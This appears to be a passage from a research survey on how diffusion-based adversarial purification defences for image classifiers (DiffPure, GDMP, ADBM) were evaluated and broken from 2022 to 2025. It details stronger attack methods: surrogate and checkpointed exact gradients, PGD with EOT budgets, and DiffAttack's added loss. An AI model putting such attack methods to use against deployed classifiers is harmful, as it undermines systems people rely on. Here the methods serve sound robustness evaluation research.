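Lee and Kim varied the length of the surrogate. They also tested it on the deterministic ten-step purifier for which they had exact gradients. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, using PGD with EOT:

| Defence | Gradient used by the attacker | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38 |
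| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84 |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12 |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93 |
| Deterministic version, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47 |
| Deterministic version, 10 steps | Exact | 10 | 35.96 |
| Deterministic version, 10 steps | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41 |

Replacing adjoint gradients with those of the 20-step surrogate lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by 27.5 points. The attack algorithm, perturbation limit and scoring were the same in both cases, so the gradient accounts for the difference. Even the crude 4-step surrogate lowered robust accuracy by over 11 points more than the adjoint method did.

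Among the purifiers in the table, only the deterministic one allows a comparison between the surrogate and an exact gradient. The surrogate's bias made almost no difference there, because the result with a 4-step surrogate was within half a point of the result with the exact gradient, less than the margin of error.

The random version's robust accuracy kept falling as the surrogate got longer, by 12.8 points between 4 and 10 steps and by another 3.3 points between 10 and 20. Lee and Kim didn't have enough memory to go further, and there is no sign in these figures that the fall would have stopped at 20 steps. *ADBM* later reported a robust accuracy about five points lower with exact gradients, for DiffPure with a larger classifier and the same numbers of updates and runs.

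Experiments in *ADBM* also suggest why short random runs make poor surrogates. Cutting the random sampler from 100 steps to five reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 90.49% to 68.75%, while the deterministic sampler's accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 92.38%. A random purifier with four or five steps damages images that DiffPure would have restored, so an attacker who uses it is optimising against a noticeably different system.

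### Guidance can help the attacker

The largest drop in Lee and Kim's study was for GDMP, another diffusion purifier from 2022. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that GDMP's developers claimed 90.10% robust accuracy. Lee and Kim measured 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% when they attacked it with surrogate gradients.

GDMP purifies each image four times in a row, with 36 noising steps and 36 denoising steps each time, so it runs the denoising network 144 times. Lee and Kim's surrogate kept all four rounds but used six denoising steps in each, for a total of 24.

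GDMP also differs from DiffPure in using guidance. At every denoising step, it moves the partly cleaned image in the direction that reduces its distance from a noisy copy of the input. This is meant to preserve the content of the picture, since a purifier that adds a lot of noise may otherwise return a realistic image of something else.

Lee and Kim tested the purifier with and without guidance. Its robust accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance based on the mean squared error between pixel values, and 6.88% with guidance based on SSIM, which measures similarity by comparing local patterns of brightness and contrast.

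A likely explanation is that GDMP steers towards its input, which is the attacker's image. Guidance therefore preserves some of the adversarial change along with the picture's content. It also gives the attacker a second way to influence the output, because the input directly affects every denoising step instead of only the starting point. BPDA can't exploit this because it doesn't use the purifier's derivative.

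*ADBM* found the same ranking with exact gradients, at 22.07% for GDMP and about 42% for DiffPure. When the attack used for evaluation is weak, a feature that makes a purifier easier to break can look like an improvement.

### How much came from the change of attack

Nie and colleagues' main result for DiffPure was 70.64% robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim's was 46.84%. Better gradients don't explain all of that difference, because Lee and Kim also replaced AutoAttack with PGD. When they ran AutoAttack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60%. According to their appendix, they used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with 100 updates and 20 gradients per update, and evaluated DiffPure with surrogate gradients.

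Together, the two studies cover all four combinations of gradient and attack:

| Attack on DiffPure | Adjoint gradients | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64 | 63.60 |
| PGD with EOT | 74.38 | 46.84 |

(The AutoAttack figure with adjoint gradients is from Nie and colleagues, who took the lower score from two versions of AutoAttack. The other three are from Lee and Kim. Each study used 512 images, possibly different ones.)

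Switching from adjoint to surrogate gradients lowered robust accuracy by 7 points with AutoAttack and by 27.5 points with PGD. Switching from AutoAttack to PGD lowered it by nearly 17 points with surrogate gradients, but with adjoint gradients PGD was slightly weaker than AutoAttack. Most of the total drop appeared only when Lee and Kim changed both the gradients and the attack, so it can't be divided into a fixed share for each. An evaluator in 2022 who compared the two attacks using adjoint gradients would have had no reason to prefer PGD.

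Lee and Kim also compared the attacks on purifiers with only five denoising steps, where the attacker could differentiate through the same five steps the defence used. PGD was generally stronger there too, so AutoAttack's weakness doesn't depend on the surrogate's bias. PGD's lead grew as the purifier added more noise at the start, which suggests that randomness makes AutoAttack less effective.

One of several possible reasons is the way AutoAttack uses the loss. Its version for randomised defences runs only its two variants of PGD, as Nie and colleagues note, and both use the loss to determine when to shorten their steps and which point to restart from. With a randomised defence, they may choose a point only because the noise there happened to favour the attacker. The attack could then return to a mediocre image and take steps too small to get away from it. PGD with a fixed step size does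 not use the loss in this way.

AutoAttack also counts successes too readily. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested it on classifiers that apply random transformations to each image, and found it much weaker than a simple EOT attack. Part of the reason, according to the paper, is that AutoAttack usually stops working on an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong, to save computation. This is sensible for a deterministic classifier, which will always get that image wrong, but a randomised classifier may have made a single error by chance.

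Suppose an altered image fools the purifier on 5% of runs. An attack that checks the image 14 times has about an even chance of seeing at least one error, counting the image as broken and stopping. When the evaluator purifies the image again for the final score, the defence classifies it correctly 95% of the time. If the attack had continued, it might have found an image that fools the defence on most runs.

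*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* traces this problem to specific lines of AutoAttack's code and corrects it. The corrected version evaluates each candidate image 20 times and keeps the one that the defence gets wrong most often. This lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the 55.96% that the paper measured with PGD. For two other diffusion purifiers, the correction lowered robust accuracy by about ten points and made AutoAttack slightly stronger than PGD. AutoAttack took nearly 25 hours on one purifier, five times as long as PGD.

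All these attacks used exact gradients, yet they left DiffPure's robust accuracy about nine points higher than Lee and Kim's surrogate attack did. For PGD, the gap may be due to the number of updates. The 2024 attack made 20 updates with ten gradients each, whereas Lee and Kim made 200 with 20 each. So an attack with exact gradients can still be weak if it stops early.

AutoAttack can also inflate measured robustness because it returns the original image, instead of its best attempt, when it fails to make a classifier mislabel that image. Croce and colleagues had shown the effect of this on SODEF, the defence that looked helpful with adjoint gradients and harmful with exact ones. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) had added SODEF to an adversarially trained classifier and reported higher robustness under AutoAttack.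 One of its tests ran AutoAttack on the classifier without SODEF, then passed the resulting images to SODEF.

When Croce and colleagues repeated that test, SODEF kept 60.9% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the original classifier. But the attack returned the original image whenever it failed to fool the classifier. It failed on most images, so most of those that SODEF received were unaltered. They then ran a similar attack that always returned its best attempt, and SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the original classifier's. This attack used no gradient through SODEF, and the result agrees with Lee and Kim's finding that SODEF made the classifier easier to break. Returning the original image also overstates the robustness of a randomised purifier, because an attempt that failed once might have succeeded on the next run.

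The choice of attack can even change which kind of defence appears better. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that adversarial training does better under PGD with EOT, while purification does better under AutoAttack. *ADBM* deals with this by testing each defence with the attack that researchers consider strongest against it, which is AutoAttack for adversarially trained classifiers and PGD with EOT for purifiers. This is fairer than using the same attack on every defence, because the strongest attack gives the tightest upper bound on a defence's robustness.

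### A defence with gradually increasing noise

Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier. Like GDMP, it noises and denoises the image several times, but it uses no guidance, and the amount of noise increases from one round to the next.

In their ImageNet experiments, a purifier with one round classified 64.80% of unaltered images correctly and had 19.84% robust accuracy at the 4/255 limit. A second round at the same noise level raised robust accuracy to 25.00% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 59.06%. Starting with light noise allows more rounds while losing less of the image.

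Since this defence runs even longer than DiffPure, Lee and Kim again needed a surrogate to attack it. It was unclear which rounds the surrogate should include. On ImageNet, attacks worked best when they used the same number of rounds as the defence. The one-round purifier kept 19.84% accuracy against a one-round attack and 26.84% against a two-round attack. For the new defence, they tried six surrogates on CIFAR-10 and reported the lowest accuracy, 55.82%.

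That score came from a surrogate with only seven denoising steps: one at a low noise level, one at a medium level and five at the highest. A surrogate with 20 steps spread over the same three levels was no stronger and left 56.80%. The three surrogates that used only the highest noise level left between 60.16% and 62.73%. For this defence, covering all the noise levels mattered more than the number of steps.

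If Lee and Kim had tried only the weakest of the six, their defence would have appeared about seven points more robust. They compared several to guard against this, but none of the six is the full defence, so their figure of 55.82% may still be too high. It is nine points higher than DiffPure's under the same kind of attack, but well below the 65.24% that the best adversarially trained classifier in Nie and colleagues' comparison kept under AutoAttack. So even this improved purifier did not beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which DiffPure had appeared to do in 2022.

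On ImageNet, Lee and Kim's defence still scored higher than adversarial training, but this result is less secure than the CIFAR-10 one because the attack was weaker. To reduce computation, they made 20 PGD updates instead of 200, and memory limited the surrogate to ten runs of the denoising network. Both restrictions tend to raise the measured robustness of a randomised purifier. Adversarially trained classifiers don't have this advantage, since an attacker can compute their gradients exactly and quickly.

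### Advice for evaluators

Lee and Kim recommend that evaluators backpropagate through the whole purifier if memory allows, and through a surrogate process otherwise. They advise against relying on BPDA or the adjoint method. For randomised purifiers, they recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack, with 200 updates and 20 gradients per update on CIFAR-10. For deterministic defences such as SODEF, they used standard AutoAttack.

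Following this advice takes a lot of computation. One of their experiments, in which each purification ran the network 30 times, took almost ten days on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. Computation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs, so exact gradients through DiffPure's 100 steps would have taken about a month, even with enough memory.

Other researchers adopted the procedure anyway. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses the same 200 updates and 20 gradients in its PGD tests on CIFAR-10, alongside AutoAttack. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses surrogate gradients in all its experiments, citing Lee and Kim's finding that they produce stronger attacks. However, Lee and Kim compared surrogate gradients with the adjoint method, and they had no exact gradients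 for DiffPure itself.

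## 2023 to 2024: Exact gradients within limited memory

An attacker can compute DiffPure's exact gradient on a single graphics card by storing only a few intermediate results during the denoising run and recomputing the rest afterwards. This technique, gradient checkpointing, was already well known. Tianqi Chen and colleagues had described it in 2016 as a way to train very deep networks with less memory. In 2023 and 2024, several teams used it to attack diffusion purifiers, and the best of these attacks left DiffPure with about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

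### How checkpointing works

Instead of the internal values of all 100 network runs, checkpointing stores only the images that pass from one denoising step to the next. As before, let x(t) be the image at time t and a(t) the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the whole purifier forwards without recording any internal values, and store the image after each step.
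2. Classify the purified image x(0) and backpropagate through the classifier, which gives a(0).
3. Go back to the last denoising step. Rerun it from its stored starting image x(Δ), this time recording the internal values.
4. Backpropagate a(0) through that one step to get a(Δ), then delete the internal values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier denoising step until reaching a(t*), and multiply by √α(t*) to account for the initial noising.

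In step 4, the software treats a(t − Δ) as a constant, multiplies it by the recomputed image x(t − Δ), adds up the products, and differentiates the sum with respect to x(t). By the chain rule, the result is a(t).

The adjoint method reconstructs each intermediate image x(t) with some error, whereas checkpointing reads x(t) from storage and so evaluates every derivative at an image the defence produced.

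The adjoint method avoids storing those images, but they need very little memory. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and takes up about 12 kilobytes, so all the images from a 100-step run fit in 1.2 megabytes.

The rerun must also match the original run, which means reusing the same random draws if it covers several steps in a row, or even one step of some guided purifiers. The gradient is exact only if the code handles such details correctly, and in 2025 researchers found errors in some checkpointed attacks.

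### Memory and computation

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) measured how much memory checkpointing saves on a CIFAR-10 purifier processing images in batches of 16. Plain backpropagation used 14.5 GB for five denoising steps and 38.8 GB for 20, and 30 steps did not fit on a 49 GB card. With checkpointing, 20 steps took 2.8 GB and 1,000 steps took 3.9 GB.

Extending those measurements to a 100-step purifier gives roughly the following:

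| Method | Network runs held in memory at once | Images stored | Forward runs | Backward runs | Memory for 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backpropagation | 100 | none | 100 | 100 | 170–190 GB |
| One checkpoint per step | 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 3 GB |
| One checkpoint every 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 24 GB |

The last row follows a common checkpointing rule, which is to store one state every √N steps. An attacker who stores a state every k steps keeps N/k states, and must hold k more sets of values while rerunning a segment. In an ordinary deep network, a state and a set of values are similar in size, so memory use is proportional to N/k + k, which is smallest when k = √N.

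For a purifier, this rule wastes memory. Kang and colleagues measured around 100 MB of internal values per image for one network run, about 8,000 times the size of the image. Weighting the two terms by these sizes gives a best segment length k of √(100/8,000), or about 0.1 steps. A segment can't be shorter than one step, so the attacker should store the image at every step.

Both versions of checkpointing run the network forwards twice. A backward run takes about twice as long as a forward one, so the extra forward run should add about a third to the computation. Kang and colleagues measured a much smaller increase, from 1.80 to 1.82 seconds for 20 steps.

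Checkpointing does not reduce the rest of the computation. At the speed they measured, 200 PGD updates with 20 gradients each would take about two weeks for 512 images on one card. As late as 2025, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* gave both memory and time as reasons exact gradients were hard to compute, although by then only time was a serious obstacle for a purifier like DiffPure.

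### DiffAttack

Kang and colleagues combined checkpointing with a new loss in an attack called DiffAttack. They thought exact gradients might not be enough, because gradients could vanish or explode as they passed back through thousands of network layers.

Their solution was to add a loss at intermediate points in the denoising run. Let x(t) now be the image at time t while the purifier is adding noise, and x′(t) the image at the same noise level on the way back. The attacker maximises:

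L = L_class + λ · L_dev, where L_dev = E[ w(t) · d(x(t), x′(t)) ]

L_class is the usual classification loss, d measures the distance between two images, w(t) is a weight, and the average is over the random noise and a sample of time steps. The second term, the deviated-reconstruction loss, rewards changes that push the denoised images away from their noised counterparts. Images early in denoising are only a few network runs away from the input, so their gradients are less likely to vanish or explode.

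Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem linking this loss to errors in the diffusion model. It puts an upper limit on the total variation distance between the noised and denoised distributions, a quantity between 0 and 1. The limit is a sum that includes the score network's error, so if the distance is large, the error should be large too.

However, the sum also contains a term that grows with the maximum length of the score vector. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 noise level, a typical score has length √3,072/0.32, or about 170, which makes that term alone about 80 by the end of the denoising run. An upper limit of 80 on something that can't exceed 1 gives no information, so the evidence for the new loss has to come from experiments.

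In those experiments, DiffAttack cut DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit from 70.64% to 46.88% with the smaller classifier, and from 71.29% to 45.31% with the larger one. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy with the three classifiers fell from 40–45% to 28–33%. These results put DiffPure below the adversarially trained model in every row of Nie and colleagues' main comparison, including the ImageNet rows where it had led by up to eight points.

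It is hard to tell how much of this came from better gradients. Kang and colleagues present checkpointing as part of DiffAttack in general, but they don't explicitly state which gradients they used against DiffPure. They developed checkpointing mainly for purifiers based on DDPM, which denoise in discrete steps and have no differential equation for the adjoint method to solve. DiffPure does have one, and according to a later re-evaluation, DiffAttack kept the adjoint method for it. The 46.88% therefore can't count as a result for exact gradients.

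That doubt does not apply to the DDPM-based purifier, because the adjoint method could not be used on it. Its robust accuracy was 75.00% under BPDA and 54.69% under DiffAttack, but this drop combines the effects of better gradients and the new loss.

The ablations don't separate the two either. With λ at 0.1, 1 and 10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 54.69%, 46.88% and 53.12%, so the weight of the new loss matters. There is no result for λ = 0, which would show how well the attack works without that loss. Spreading the loss over the whole denoising run worked better than applying it only to the first or last third.

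DiffAttack also differs from the 2022 attack in that it keeps attacking images the classifier has already got wrong, which probably helped. It uses AutoAttack's schedule of step sizes, with 100 updates and 20 gradients per update. AutoAttack stops at the first error, and correcting this lowers DiffPure's score even without a new loss.

### Exact gradients with ordinary PGD

A simpler test of the gradient is to use checkpointing with PGD and the usual classification loss. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* to get a baseline for their own defence. They made 80 updates, averaging ten gradients for each and moving each pixel value by 1/255 per update. With the larger classifier, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 53.52% at the 8/255 limit, about 18 points below Nie and colleagues' figure. Under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, it was 75.98%, less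 than five points below their figure.

This attack had exact gradients but was still weak. In a revised version of the paper, published in 2024, Chen and colleagues increased the number of updates from 80 to 200 and measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 44.53%. The earlier attack had apparently stopped before it finished finding adversarial examples. Ten gradients per update may also have been too few. After analyzing how much DiffPure's gradients vary between runs, Chen and colleagues recommended averaging 640, but used fewer to save time.

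Chen and colleagues also found that the attacks succeeded because part of the adversarial change survived purification and fooled the classifier, and that an attacker could not make the diffusion model turn an image into one of a different class. A purified image of a cat, for example, still looked like a cat, but the classifier gave it another label.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the classifier was the main weakness and built a defence without one. It first adjusts the image in ten small steps to make it more typical of real images. It then adds noise, uses a diffusion model to predict that noise for each possible class, and chooses the class with the most accurate prediction. This defence had 73.24% robust accuracy, but they measured that with BPDA because exact gradients through all ten steps took too much memory, even with checkpointing. With a single step, robust accuracy was 69.53%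 under exact gradients and 69.92% under BPDA. BPDA may therefore be adequate for this defence, although it was misleading for DiffPure.

### A larger attack budget

*ADBM* argues that all earlier tests of DiffPure were too weak, because their gradients were approximate or their budgets were too small. Its attack combines checkpointing with Lee and Kim's budget of 200 PGD updates and 20 gradients per update. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83%, averaged over three repetitions on 512 images.

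The table shows how much the budgets of the attacks on DiffPure differ. All results are for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, and all studies used 512 test images.

| Study | Gradient | Attack | Updates | Gradients per update | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim, smaller classifier | Surrogate | PGD | 200 | 20 | 46.84 |
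| Lee and Kim, larger classifier | Surrogate | PGD | 200 | 20 | 51.13 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 version | Exact | PGD | 80 | 10 | 53.52 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 version | Exact | PGD | 200 | 10 | 44.53 |
| Kang and colleagues | Not stated | DiffAttack | 100 | 20 | 45.31 |
| *ADBM* | Exact | PGD | 200 | 20 | 45.83 |
| *ADBM* | Exact | PGD | 200 | 40 | 45.64 |
| *ADBM* | Exact | PGD | 400 | 20 | 46.16 |

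(*ADBM* quotes Lee and Kim's result for the larger classifier, which the other studies in the table also used.)

With exact gradients and at least 200 updates, every score is between 44.5% and 46.2%. That 1.7-point range is smaller than the standard error, which is about two points for a sample of this size. The studies are not fully independent, since Huanran Chen co-wrote both papers, but DiffAttack reached a similar score with a different algorithm and loss. PGD did just as well without DiffAttack's extra loss, which suggests that vanishing or exploding gradients were not a major obstacle.

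Doubling the number of updates or gradients didn't strengthen the attack. Nie and colleagues' score had been stable too, but it came from inaccurate gradients. With exact gradients, a stable score is better evidence that the attack has reached its limit, although a different algorithm or loss might still do better.

The choice of attack algorithm had a large effect even when the gradients were exact. *ADBM* compares AutoAttack and PGD on a faster version of DiffPure that denoises in five deterministic steps. Both attacks used exact gradients, with 20 per update. Robust accuracy was 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD. So if Nie and colleagues had had exact gradients in 2022 but still relied on AutoAttack, they might have reported a score in the low sixties. That would have eliminated the lead DiffPure held over adversarial training, but most of DiffPure's weakness would have gone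 undetected.

### Training the purifier to remove attacks

*ADBM* also proposes a defence, the adversarial diffusion bridge model. DiffPure's noise only partly hides the attacker's change, so the new defence trains the diffusion model to remove that change along with the noise.

During training, the model sees images of the form:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε + c(t) · δ

where x is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise and δ is an adversarial change. The coefficient is:

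c(t) = α(t*)(1 − α(t)) / [√α(t) · (1 − α(t*))]

At t*, where denoising begins, c equals √α(t*), the factor by which DiffPure's noising formula scales down the attacker's change. At t = 0, c is zero. The training examples therefore form a path from a noised adversarial image to a clean one, and the model learns to follow it.

The adversarial changes come from a three-step PGD attack on the classifier, whose parameters stay fixed. Training starts from an existing diffusion model and takes about a tenth as many steps as that model's original training. To avoid averaging over random noise at every step, the procedure draws the noise and the time t once and uses the same values for the attack and the model update that follows.

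The trained purifier was modestly more robust than DiffPure. Under the same attack, with five deterministic denoising steps each, it had 47.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. The standard deviations over three repetitions were about two points. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the scores were 47.9% and 39.7%, so the improvement is probably real. But the best adversarially trained classifier in the paper had 70.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

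Part of the 2022 case for purification held up against attacks with exact gradients. Purification still did better than the adversarially trained classifiers against some kinds of change that those classifiers had not seen in training. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1, DiffPure kept 60.8% accuracy and the best of those classifiers kept 32.29%. Under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the total size of the pixel changes, the figures were 44.3% and 12.06%.

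DiffPure lost most of its advantage against StAdv, the attack that shifts pixels. Nie and colleagues had reported 55.0% robust accuracy, but Chen and colleagues measured 12.89%, compared with about 3% to 5% for standard adversarially trained classifiers. The two studies may have set up StAdv differently, so better gradients may not explain the whole drop.

### Fewer denoising steps, similar robustness

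Exact gradients also made it possible to test whether DiffPure's long denoising run gives any protection. *ADBM* reports that a deterministic version of DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 41.21% with 100 steps, 42.16% with five, and 41.41% with one. The extra steps greatly increased the computation needed to attack the defence but did not make it more robust. A defender could use one step, which would make the defence much easier to evaluate.

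With five deterministic denoising steps, adding more noise at the start (150 noising steps instead of 100) raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

With 100 steps, the original random version kept 45.83% robust accuracy, 4.6 points more than the deterministic one, even though it was three points less accurate on unaltered images. Drawing fresh noise at every step may therefore give some real protection. Or the extra noise may just have made the average gradient harder to estimate, though doubling the number of gradients per update did not lower the random version's robust accuracy.

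## 2024: The case that randomness gives real protection

An attacker has to choose an altered image before the purifier draws its noise. Some researchers argue that this gives diffusion purification protection that better gradients can't remove. When two studies tested the idea by telling the attacker the noise in advance, purifiers like DiffPure lost most of their robustness. The researchers disagree about whether randomness is therefore a real defence or only hides weakness.

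### The argument step by step

The case rests on three premises:

1. The attacker must settle on one altered image before the defence draws its noise.
2. For most images and most draws, some small change would fool the defence.
3. Different draws are vulnerable in different directions, so a change that works for one draw usually fails for another, and no compromise between them works for most draws.

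If all three hold, even a perfect search can't find a small change that fools the defence most of the time.

To state this precisely, let w(δ, ξ) equal 1 if the change δ fools the defence under the noise draw ξ, and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who knows the draw can pick a different δ each time, but one who doesn't must pick the δ with the best average. For any defence:

max_δ E_ξ[w(δ, ξ)] ≤ E_ξ[max_δ w(δ, ξ)]

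The left side is the highest success rate an attacker can achieve without knowing the noise, and the right side is the highest rate with that knowledge. The difference between them is the real protection that randomness gives.

Suppose the draws fall into four equally likely groups, and each group has its own adversarial change, which fails on the other three. An attacker who knows the group always succeeds. Without that knowledge, the attacker succeeds 25% of the time, so the true robust accuracy on this image is 75%.

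Gradient masking can produce the same score for a different reason. Suppose one change fools the defence on 90% of draws, but the gradients are so noisy that PGD misses it and finds a change that works on only 25%. The evaluator again records 75%, although the true figure is 10%.

A measured robust accuracy therefore has three parts: the accuracy that would remain if the attacker knew the noise, the protection added by the attacker not knowing it, and the attack's failure to find the best available change. Telling the attacker the noise gives an estimate of the first part. Separating the other two is much harder because nobody knows the best available change.

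### Random and deterministic denoising

In 2022, Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a deterministic version that adds no fresh noise while denoising. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy and the deterministic version had 39.86%, although the deterministic version was slightly more accurate on unaltered images. They suggested that the deterministic version was easier to attack because it contained much less randomness.

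Even on those figures, randomness can't be the whole explanation. Nie and colleagues also tried Langevin sampling, which adds fresh noise at every step but always runs the score network at the noise level of a clean image, and its robust accuracy was only 38.54%.

All these scores also came from adjoint gradients. The randomness may have made the gradients less accurate as well as hindering the attack, and AutoAttack performs poorly when the loss varies from run to run. Later studies that used exact gradients and PGD found a much smaller gap. *ADBM* reported 4.6 points, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reported 5.1 points, with 47.27% for random denoising and 42.19% for deterministic denoising. Most of the 31-point gap from 2022 therefore seems to have come from how Nie and colleagues attacked the two versions.

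But the small gap doesn't refute the argument that randomness gives real protection. The deterministic version still adds random noise to the image before denoising, so its attacker doesn't know which noise was drawn either. A proper test has to remove all the randomness.

### Attackers who know the noise

The Sun Yat-Sen team did this by giving the attacker both the model and the noise values the defence would use. They tested a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Their PGD attack made 20 updates with exact gradients and averaged ten gradients per update in the standard setting.

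| What the attacker knows about the noise | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Only its distribution | 47.27 |
| The values added before denoising | 45.41 |
| The values added during denoising | 35.25 |
| All the values | 16.80 |

An attacker who knew only the initial noise gained about two points, one who knew only the denoising noise gained 12, and one who knew both gained 30. The defence therefore kept much of its robustness as long as one source of noise stayed unknown to the attacker. The version with deterministic denoising lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise, which is the only noise it uses.

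These results count against the original explanation of why purification works, that noise washes out the attacker's change. The defence adds the same amount of noise whether or not the attacker knows the values, so that knowledge should have made little difference if washing out were the main mechanism.

The team points out that a real attacker who learned the seed of the defence's random number generator could know the noise. Under the usual white-box rules, though, the attacker doesn't know it. The 16.80% helps diagnose where the robustness comes from, but it isn't the defence's robust accuracy in normal use.

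Some of the 30-point gap also came from a weak attack. When the attacker didn't know the noise, averaging ten gradients instead of using one cut robust accuracy from 60.25% to 47.27%. A larger attack, with 200 updates and 20 gradients per update, cut it to 41.02%. At least six points of the original gap were therefore a failure to find better changes, and the remaining 24 may include more of the same. (The team also scored each image on a single purification, a rule that other researchers disputed, and in 2025 researchers re-ran the attack with corrected gradient code.)

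### Do different draws share a weakness?

The argument depends most on its third premise, that no single change works for most draws. The Sun Yat-Sen team tested this by choosing 128 sets of noise values and giving them all to the attacker. The attacker averaged the gradients over the 128 sets and took one step in the direction of the average gradient. This raised the classifier's loss only moderately, while a step aimed at a single known draw raised it sharply. The team concluded that randomness helps even when the attacker knows every possible draw.

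This is suggestive, but a single step from the original image is a weak search. An attack with many updates might find a change that works for most of the 128 sets even if the first average gradient doesn't point towards it.

The team also mapped how the loss changes around an image in two directions, one found by an attack that knew the noise and the other by an attack that didn't. The loss rose steeply in the first direction and much more gently in the second. In adversarially trained classifiers, by contrast, the loss tends to rise gently in every direction. The team concluded that diffusion purifiers stay vulnerable but that randomness leads attackers away from the most effective direction. The map includes only those two directions, so it can't show whether a better compromise direction exists.

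Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, directly measured how much different draws have in common. They fixed the random seeds, designed an attack for one draw, and tested the altered images on that draw and a different one. They used exact gradients on CIFAR-10 but BPDA on ImageNet, where exact gradients took too long.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
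|---|---|---|
| Unknown noise, one gradient per update | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Unknown noise, 15 gradients per update | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Designed for one draw, tested on another | 77.4 | 66.3 |
| Designed for one draw, tested on the same one | 23.7 | 29.5 |

The purifier classified about 86% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. An attack designed for one draw of the purifier's random noise reduced that accuracy by 62 percentage points on the same draw, but by only about eight on another. The image changes designed for two different draws had an average similarity of just 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Averaging 15 gradients produced changes with a similarity of 0.17 to the best ones found for a known draw.

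These results support the defenders' third premise, but Liu and Wei count only the 23.7% as genuine robustness and call the rest gradient masking that EOT can't remove. They consider EOT a transfer attack because it targets the average over many draws, while the evaluator tests a single one.

The disagreement is mostly about what the attacker should be allowed to know. An attacker who must choose an image before the defense makes its random draw should target the average over possible draws, because the best direction for the actual draw can't be known yet. If the draw stays secret, the only part of the gap that should be called gradient masking is the attacker's failure to find the image that works best on average.

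A rough calculation indicates how effective that compromise could be. Liu and Wei propose that a change fools the defence when it moves the image far enough in a vulnerable direction, while movement in other directions hardly matters. Suppose each draw has one such direction and any two of these directions have similarity ρ. The average of very many of them then has similarity √ρ to each one, which is about 0.29 when ρ = 0.08. An ideal compromise would therefore push the image only about 29% as far in each draw's vulnerable direction as an attack designed for that draw. It would be about as effective as a known-noise attack with a limit of 2.3/255 instead of 8/255.

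More accurate gradients can't raise that ceiling, so on this model the protection is partly real. But the attack with 15 gradients reached a similarity of only 0.17, which suggests it fell well short of the best compromise.

Liu and Wei's attack also made unusually small changes to the image. It made 40 updates, each one-thirtieth of the perturbation limit, so a pixel value whose gradient kept changing sign could stay far from the limit. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The changes from their 15-gradient attack had an average length of 1.19, not much more than the 1.00 of uniform random noise within the same limit. An attack that uses so little of the allowed perturbation will exaggerate the benefit of randomness, and its low similarity scores may understate how much the draws have in common.

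### How purification shrinks differences

Even when the attacker knew all the noise, the purifiers kept 16.80% robust accuracy in one study and 23.7% in the other, while the classifier alone kept essentially none. Liu and Wei attribute the remaining robustness to purification shrinking the differences between inputs.

They added small random changes to an image and purified the altered copies with the same noise draw. The copies lay at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.00 from their centre before purification and 0.24 afterwards. When the noise varied from run to run, the purified copies spread out to a distance of 3.28. The noise draw accounted for about 170 times as much variance in the purified images as the changes to the input did.

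On average, purification moved attacked images further from the originals, from a distance of 1.08 to 3.64, although people often assume it brings them back. For a given random draw, the purifier moves an image and those near it to a different place and packs them tightly together, so the attacker's change remains but is much smaller.

Liu and Wei measure this effect with a compression rate:

compression rate = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

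where f is the purifier with its noise fixed, and η is a small random change to the image x. With 100 noising and 100 denoising steps, the rate was 0.231 on CIFAR-10. An attack of 8/255 then reaches the classifier at roughly the strength of one of 1.85/255.

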